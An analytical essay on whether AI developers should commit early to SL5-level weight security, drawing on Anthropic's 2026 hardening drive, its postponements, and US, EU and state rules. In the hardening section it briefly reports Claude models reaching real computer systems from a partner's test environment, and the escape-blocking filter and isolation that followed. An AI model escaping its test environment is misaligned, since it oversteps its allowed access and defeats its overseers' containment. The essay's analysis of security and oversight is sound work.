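The postponement may well have been the right choice. AI systems were quickly getting better at hacking in the spring of 2026, and general hardening helps immediately against many kinds of attackers. The argument for early commitments is compatible with this, because it depends on such decisions adding up to a late start even when each is reasonable at the time. One postponement of four and a half months can't establish that pattern, though several in a row would.

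This episode shows why it would help to have a budget that only the board can cut, as Alder, the invented company with a complete roadmap, did. Anthropic could move resources from the mock environment to hardening because both drew on the same pool. Protecting resources would make a company less flexible in a real emergency, but without that protection, a deadline mostly ensures that people will hear about a delay.

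The record fits the weak form of premise 4 fairly well. Public goals probably helped get some exploratory work done, and they certainly made the delay visible. The strong form has not really been tested, because Anthropic has never published a dated plan for the parts that take years. A plan like Alder's would be a better test. If Anthropic publishes one and keeps funding it through the next urgent problem, the case for written goals will be much stronger.

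### Work without a public deadline

Anthropic considered setting another deadline for its data-retention goal and decided against it. Some business customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which Anthropic doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. This protects their privacy but makes it harder to detect misuse. In February the company promised an internal report on the problem by 1 April, and said that within six weeks of finishing the report, it would either publish a new goal or announce that it wouldn't.

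Anthropic finished the report on 29 March. On 5 May, the day it postponed the mock environment, it announced that it would not set a new goal and would instead rely on its internal processes to drive a major project on data retention for certain future models.

On 1 September, about four months later, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a system that keeps the data in cloud storage controlled by the customer but still lets Anthropic look for misuse. The company had worked on it with more than 100 customers and planned to phase it in from later that autumn. Anthropic didn't describe the system as the outcome of the May project, but it addresses the same problem and the timing fits. If the two are connected, the company was right that it didn't need a deadline.

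This is evidence against the strong form, but only for a particular kind of work. Large customers wanted private data handling, and Anthropic wanted to sell them its newest models, so someone was always asking about progress. No customer is waiting for a shielded research building in the same way. The data handling project also took months, so the managers who started it could expect to see it finished.

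Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next model is a more serious challenge, because it directly concerned weight security. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei, the chief executive, explaining that Anthropic had decided its next generation of models needed a higher standard of security and alignment than the company had at the time. It therefore moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks was very substantial when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

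None of the roadmap's October goals required this. CyberScoop also reports that Anthropic will experiment with waiting two weeks before it uses a frontier model to train later ones. The company was evidently willing to give up valuable time for security without having promised to, at least for measures it could put in place by January.

In October, Anthropic reported that it had broadly achieved its moonshot goals, and within weeks it judged the security of its weights inadequate for the next model. Both judgements can be right, because the roadmap's goals were to finish certain projects, while the decision to delay depended on whether the weights were secure enough.

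## Law, government help and self-interest as other drivers

The strong form of premise 4 is false if even one pressure other than a written commitment would get work on SL5 started in time. The candidates are the company's own interest, shared technical standards, the law and government support. Under any of them, someone would have to order a building or a chip while the need is still a forecast, then keep paying for about three years.

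### Anthropic's hardening drive

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to harden its defences. The effort took priority over other work, including research where necessary. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company thought its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Staff were also running autonomous agents on a scale that the usual access controls and monitoring were not built for, and the company was adding infrastructure quickly.

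Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before going back to its old work, and most had met them by early summer.

The company lists six results but didn't publish how long each took, so the last column of this table is a rough judgement based on the kind of work involved.

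| Measure | What it makes harder | What it waits for | Likely duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data | Using a stolen account | A decision and an approval process | Weeks |
| Computing clusters that block all outbound traffic by default | Sending weights out | A list of legitimate connections | Weeks to months |
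| Internal services that verify each other's identity | Moving from one hacked system to the next | Changes to many programs | Months |
| Retirement of old configurations and shared services | Exploiting neglected systems | Replacements for anything that still depends on them | Months |
| Tighter isolation of running workloads | Breaking out of one workload into another | Testing | Weeks to months |
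| More monitoring of individual machines | Working unnoticed | Software, and people to follow up alerts | Weeks to months |

All six are quick by the standards of SL5. None needed construction work, a new chip or a change in the law. Blocking outbound traffic comes closest to something in the SL5 draft, but the draft calls for hardware to enforce the limit, whereas an intruder with enough access might change a software rule.

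The drive was also cheap compared with a secure site. If 150 engineers worked on it for three months and each cost the company $500,000 a year (an invented but plausible figure), their time cost about $19 million. Postponing features probably cost more than that, but the total was still likely far below the $2 billion used earlier to illustrate the cost of preparing for SL5.

In April, 150 product engineers at Anthropic dropped their work for a security drive that the company hadn't promised the public. Its roadmap did include general security improvements, so the drive wasn't entirely separate from a written goal. But those improvements weren't due until July 2027, and a deadline 15 months away doesn't explain the hurry. The drive is therefore good evidence that a company will do a lot of security work without a binding promise if it feels exposed.

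It's much weaker evidence about SL5, because Anthropic was reacting to a model it already had. A company that waits until it has the model to start a three-year project finishes about three years late. The drive even competed with slow work, since a month later Anthropic postponed its study of isolated networks in favour of general hardening.

The drive largely missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached real computer systems from a partner's test environment. The company again responded quickly to a problem everyone could see. Within about a month, it had paused the affected tests, built a filter that blocks escape attempts as they happen, and moved its riskiest internal tests into stronger isolation.

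### Slow work that pays for itself

AI companies already plan years ahead without being pressed for a public promise. They buy land, order turbines and reserve chips for data centres that will open in two years and start earning money then. But shielding a data centre to meet SL5 mostly prevents harm to other people. IAPS, like Nevo, expects private firms to underinvest in security for this reason.

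When security is profitable, companies can start slow work on it without a written commitment. In its July draft on data-centre security, NIST describes a three-way "Trust Dilemma" in shared data centres. Customers want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and operators worry about malicious code from both. Confidential computing helps address these concerns, so chip vendors have a commercial reason to offer it. Nvidia was selling it by 2023, before RAND published its scale of security levels.

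That is a counterexample to the strong form, but only for part of one component. Commercial products still exclude physical attacks, presumably because few customers would pay extra for a chip that resists a state with time to take it apart. The market might improve the security of accelerators without ever protecting them against such attacks.

Companies' self-interest in security could also grow as they automate their own research. A company whose main asset is an automated researcher has more to lose from theft than one that sells chat subscriptions. But executives will feel this most strongly once the automated researcher is doing valuable work, and by then it will be too late to start constructing a secure building.

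### Shared standards

The SL5 Task Force began as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit. In an early description, it had about 50 participants. By March 2026 its technical track alone had 100, with working groups on machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel. A separate group of executives and officials advises on direction and on obstacles to adoption.

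The draft standard's acknowledgements include Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer. They also include a former security chief of Google DeepMind and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA). The people listed contributed to the draft but don't necessarily endorse all of it. According to MATS, Lisa Thiergart now leads this work as chief executive of Security Level 5, a security lab.

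Senior security staff at two leading developers helped to specify SL5 although neither company had publicly promised to reach it. This counts against the strong form, because a specification is the first slow step, and architects and chip designers can't do much without one. But it counts only a little, because the companies' main contribution was some staff time and the initiative came from outside.

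A standard can also help several companies ask a vendor for the same thing. Suppose adding SL5 features to an accelerator would cost a vendor $300 million, and four developers would each gain $120 million from them. No single developer would pay for the work. Together they would gain $480 million, so the work is worth doing, but each would prefer that the other three paid.

That temptation remains even after the developers agree on the specification. A contract that takes effect only if all four sign, at $75 million each, would remove it, because a developer that refused would lose the chip. But the contract is itself a written commitment. Unlike the promises in a safety framework, it is made between the companies and a vendor, and no company can revise it alone.

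NIST could eventually do more, because its standards often become requirements. Its draft SP 800-239 was published on 27 July 2026 and was open for comments until 25 September. The draft recommends close monitoring, continuous checks on every user and device, confidential computing, and human approval for critical actions such as putting a model into production. Like supporters of early preparation, it also recommends designing security into a data centre from the start.

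But the draft covers only the computing environment. NIST leaves the site, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel to a related project. These areas include most of the parts of SL5 with long lead times. NIST recommends practices but doesn't grade them by the attackers they defend against, so a company can't use the draft to work out whether it has reached SL4 or SL5.

Officials do know about the more demanding work. NIST (2026) published the agenda of a workshop held a few days before the draft came out. Thiergart presented the SL5 standard there, and her colleague Luis Cosio presented "AI705", which adapts the government's rules for secure rooms to AI data centres. A RAND researcher spoke about a standard for SL3, and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, presented its own framework for data-centre security. If official standards start near SL3, where leading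 companies' security is now, they'll be more useful for raising minimum security than for getting anyone to SL5.

The SL5 draft is voluntary for private companies, but *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes how it could become mandatory for some of them. The draft builds on SP 800-53, a NIST catalogue that was also once only guidance and that federal contractors now have to implement. The draft could get into contracts the same way, and the government could then buy AI services only from data centres that comply.

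IAPS favours a standard that begins with current best practice and later reaches the level needed against the most capable states. Governments could refer to it in purchasing rules and export licences, and companies could use it to show investors, insurers and customers how secure they are. This would give a company a financial reason to build a secure site early if the later stages are published with dates. A company would have no reason to go beyond the baseline if purchasers announced nothing more. But if they announced in 2027 that certain contracts would require protection against the most capable states from 2031, it would have time for a three-year programme.

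The timing is discouraging so far. The White House called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. A year later, NIST had a first public draft of an analysis to prepare for guidelines on one part of the problem.

### What the laws require

California enacted SB 53, its law on frontier AI, on 29 September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders and outsiders (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Each developer chooses its own protections, so it could design its security to stop criminals, explain this clearly and satisfy the disclosure duty without planning for SL4.

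But SB 53 can make a company's promises enforceable. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, a developer must implement and comply with its framework as well as publish it, and AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists civil penalties for violations. If Alder, the invented company with a complete roadmap, put its dated steps in its framework, missing one could lead to a penalty as well as embarrassment. A California Senate press release from the bill's sponsor says SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments".

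The law therefore supports written commitments at least as much as it competes with them, because it supplies the consequence that most published plans lack. Unfortunately, it also gives companies a reason to write less. A developer can avoid having an SL5 deadline by never mentioning SL5, and one that wants to sound ambitious can put its dates in a separate document as goals it may revise. Karnofsky's point that strict readers lead a company to promise less applies even more when the reader is a state attorney general.

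New York's RAISE Act imposes a similar duty to describe the security of unreleased weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. In the New York State Senate's text of the act, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, legislators say that safety will depend partly on developers taking care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. That principle might justify SL5 for an automated researcher, but it appears in a statement of intent and doesn't specify what to build.

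The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, developers define a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including non-state attackers and insiders. A developer that expects states to target it would have to consider state attackers too. The code doesn't set SL4 or SL5 as a minimum.

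Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposes broader requirements for the United States. Large developers would have to run a security programme that can withstand attacks by both outsiders and insiders and is "scaled to the consequences of compromise". They would also have to test their defences regularly, report the categories of weakness they found, give a government agency detailed documents on request, and certify each year that they had followed their published frameworks.

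Under that wording, an agency might conclude that a model able to automate AI research needs SL5. But if it did so only once the model existed, the developer would be years behind. The security provisions don't require preparation for future models. This is odd, because Anthropic makes the lead-time argument itself in the second half of the same document, where it says that the most important investments in society's defences against biological and cyber attacks take years to build and can't be set up in a crisis.

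| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | What it asks for on weights | Does it require SL4 or SL5? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, California | Enacted in 2025 | Publish a description of the protection, and comply with it | No |
| RAISE Act, New York | In force from 1 January 2027 | Publish a similar description | No |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Name the attackers to be stopped and protect against them | No |
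| NIST SP 800-239 | Draft, voluntary | Follow recommended practices for the computing environment | No |
| Anthropic's proposal | Not law | Match security to the harm a theft could do | Possibly, if an agency interpreted it that way |

Companies feel little pressure to prepare for attacks that nobody hears about. Reporting rules could add pressure, but they also have gaps. According to a California Assembly analysis, SB 53 counts unauthorised access to weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in harm. A state that copied a model and quietly used it for research might never cause such an incident. Anthropic's proposal would count any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights. IAPS notes that OpenAI didn't notify the authorities after a significant breach in 2023 because it thought the attacker had no connection to a foreign government.

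Law could still make developers start in time. A legislature could require any developer above a certain size to have a secure site by 2031, with a chip contract by 2028 and an approved building design by 2029. The developer couldn't change those dates, and its American rivals would face them too, so it wouldn't fall behind them by being careful. If such a law passed and companies obeyed it, the strong form of premise 4 would be false, because a company that had promised nothing would still have started in time.

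Passing it would take a while. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The governor signed it that December and signed an amended version in March 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect about 18 months after the first vote, even though it mainly requires disclosure. Some of that delay would do no harm in a law about buildings, because companies could start work when it passed rather than when it took effect. But legislators would need a much more settled specification than the current SL5 draft, or they'd risk forcing everyone to build the wrong thing.

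The federal government may be moving faster, though less openly. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the Trump administration's arrangements a "de facto AI model licensing system". In mid-October the administration still had not released the framework behind them, and it was unclear which models the framework covered or who could read it. A developer that has seen a secret requirement can plan for it, but will struggle to get competing bids from builders and chip vendors that haven't seen it.

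### Government help

RAND thinks reaching SL5 will probably require help from national security agencies. A company can't search intelligence files to check a job applicant, for example, or hire the NSA's hackers to test its network. Thiergart and colleagues mention classified contracts, information sharing and new legal powers as possible ways to improve vetting.

In his plan for a national sprint, Nevo also proposes that the government license or release what it can of its technology for resisting tampering and hiding electronic emissions. It has refused to share some of this technology in the past. He suggests quicker security clearances, so that officials can warn key staff about specific threats, and an intelligence programme to watch for attempts to steal or sabotage AI systems. The government might also keep a reserve of critical AI components, as it does with oil in the Strategic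 Petroleum Reserve.

Nevo proposes full-scale secure data centres that the government would own and public-private partnerships would operate, as contractors run the Department of Energy's national laboratories. A company could then bring a model to a site it hadn't paid for. Nevo stresses that building this capacity doesn't oblige anyone to use it, so it needn't slow AI development. The government could later require companies to adopt the protections, pay them to do so or leave the choice to them.

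If the government did this in time, companies wouldn't need to commit years ahead to SL5, only to moving in. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) similarly argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the security of leading AI developers as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. On that view, premise 4 is addressed to the wrong people.

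Relying on government help has two problems. Governments also procrastinate, and a programme costing tens of billions of dollars would have to survive several annual budgets and possibly a change of president. The officials who start it may be gone before it opens. If the state took over the work from companies, it would therefore have to make its own commitment, equivalent to a multi-year roadmap, with money that later officials couldn't easily redirect.

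Government involvement also doesn't guarantee good security. IAPS points out that foreign attackers frequently breach even high-security government systems. Companies still have reason to accept government help with vetting or testing, which they can't get elsewhere, but they shouldn't assume that government interest makes their own preparations unnecessary.

As of December 2026, the strong form of premise 4 did not hold in general, because a law with deadlines, a large purchaser or a government programme could each start the slow work without a developer's promise. None of those listed here had yet done so for a whole SL5 research site. An AI company leader who wants SL5 by 2030 can't count on any of them arriving in time, so the weaker claim, that a commitment would help, is still a good practical reason to make one.

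### What one company can promise

If SL5 requires government help, a company that promises SL5 can't deliver it alone. It will either break the promise or redefine "SL5" as whatever it managed to build. RAND's judgement makes this a serious objection. SB 53 does too, because a company would be unwise to put an outcome it doesn't control into a framework it must legally comply with.

Some invented probabilities show the size of the problem. Suppose that reaching SL5 by 2030 requires the company to finish its own work, a chip vendor to deliver a suitable accelerator, and the government to provide vetting and testing. If the chances are 80%, 70% and 50%, and they're independent, then the chance of success is

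0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 28%.

A company would fail to keep a promise to reach SL5 nearly three times in four, usually because of somebody outside it, but it would keep a promise to finish its own work four times in five.

The company should still commit to the work it can do itself. It can reserve a suitable site, pay for a design with room for shielding, negotiate with chip vendors, set up private vetting, and measure how much isolation slows its researchers. Thiergart and colleagues wrote much of their draft around steps like these and noted where private effort might not be enough. An outsider could also check these steps more easily than a claim to have reached SL5.

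A company's share of the work is worth less if the other parties may not deliver theirs, but it still has some value. A shielded hall doesn't stop a state that has recruited two of the people inside, if only government records would have exposed them. In the example, the company's finished work leads to SL5 only if the other two parties also deliver, which has a 35% chance. Even if they don't, the same hall, chips and access rules would help against attackers below the top tier, and a company now at about SL3 has many of those to defend against.

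The company's share also affects the other chances, so treating them as independent is too pessimistic. A vendor is more likely to redesign a chip for a customer that has signed a contract, and officials are more likely to set up a vetting scheme if a secure site is under construction and needs staff. But if each party waits for the others to go first, the 28% falls to zero.

A sensible commitment would therefore have two parts. First, the company would do the design work, vendor negotiations and productivity trials regardless of what others did, because these are relatively cheap and give the others something to respond to. Second, it would make the most expensive construction conditional on specific help by a specific date, such as a working government vetting scheme by the end of 2028. If the help didn't come, the company would have to publish what was missing and whom it had asked to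 provide it. Officials would then have a deadline too, and it would be harder for the company and the government to blame each other if construction never started.
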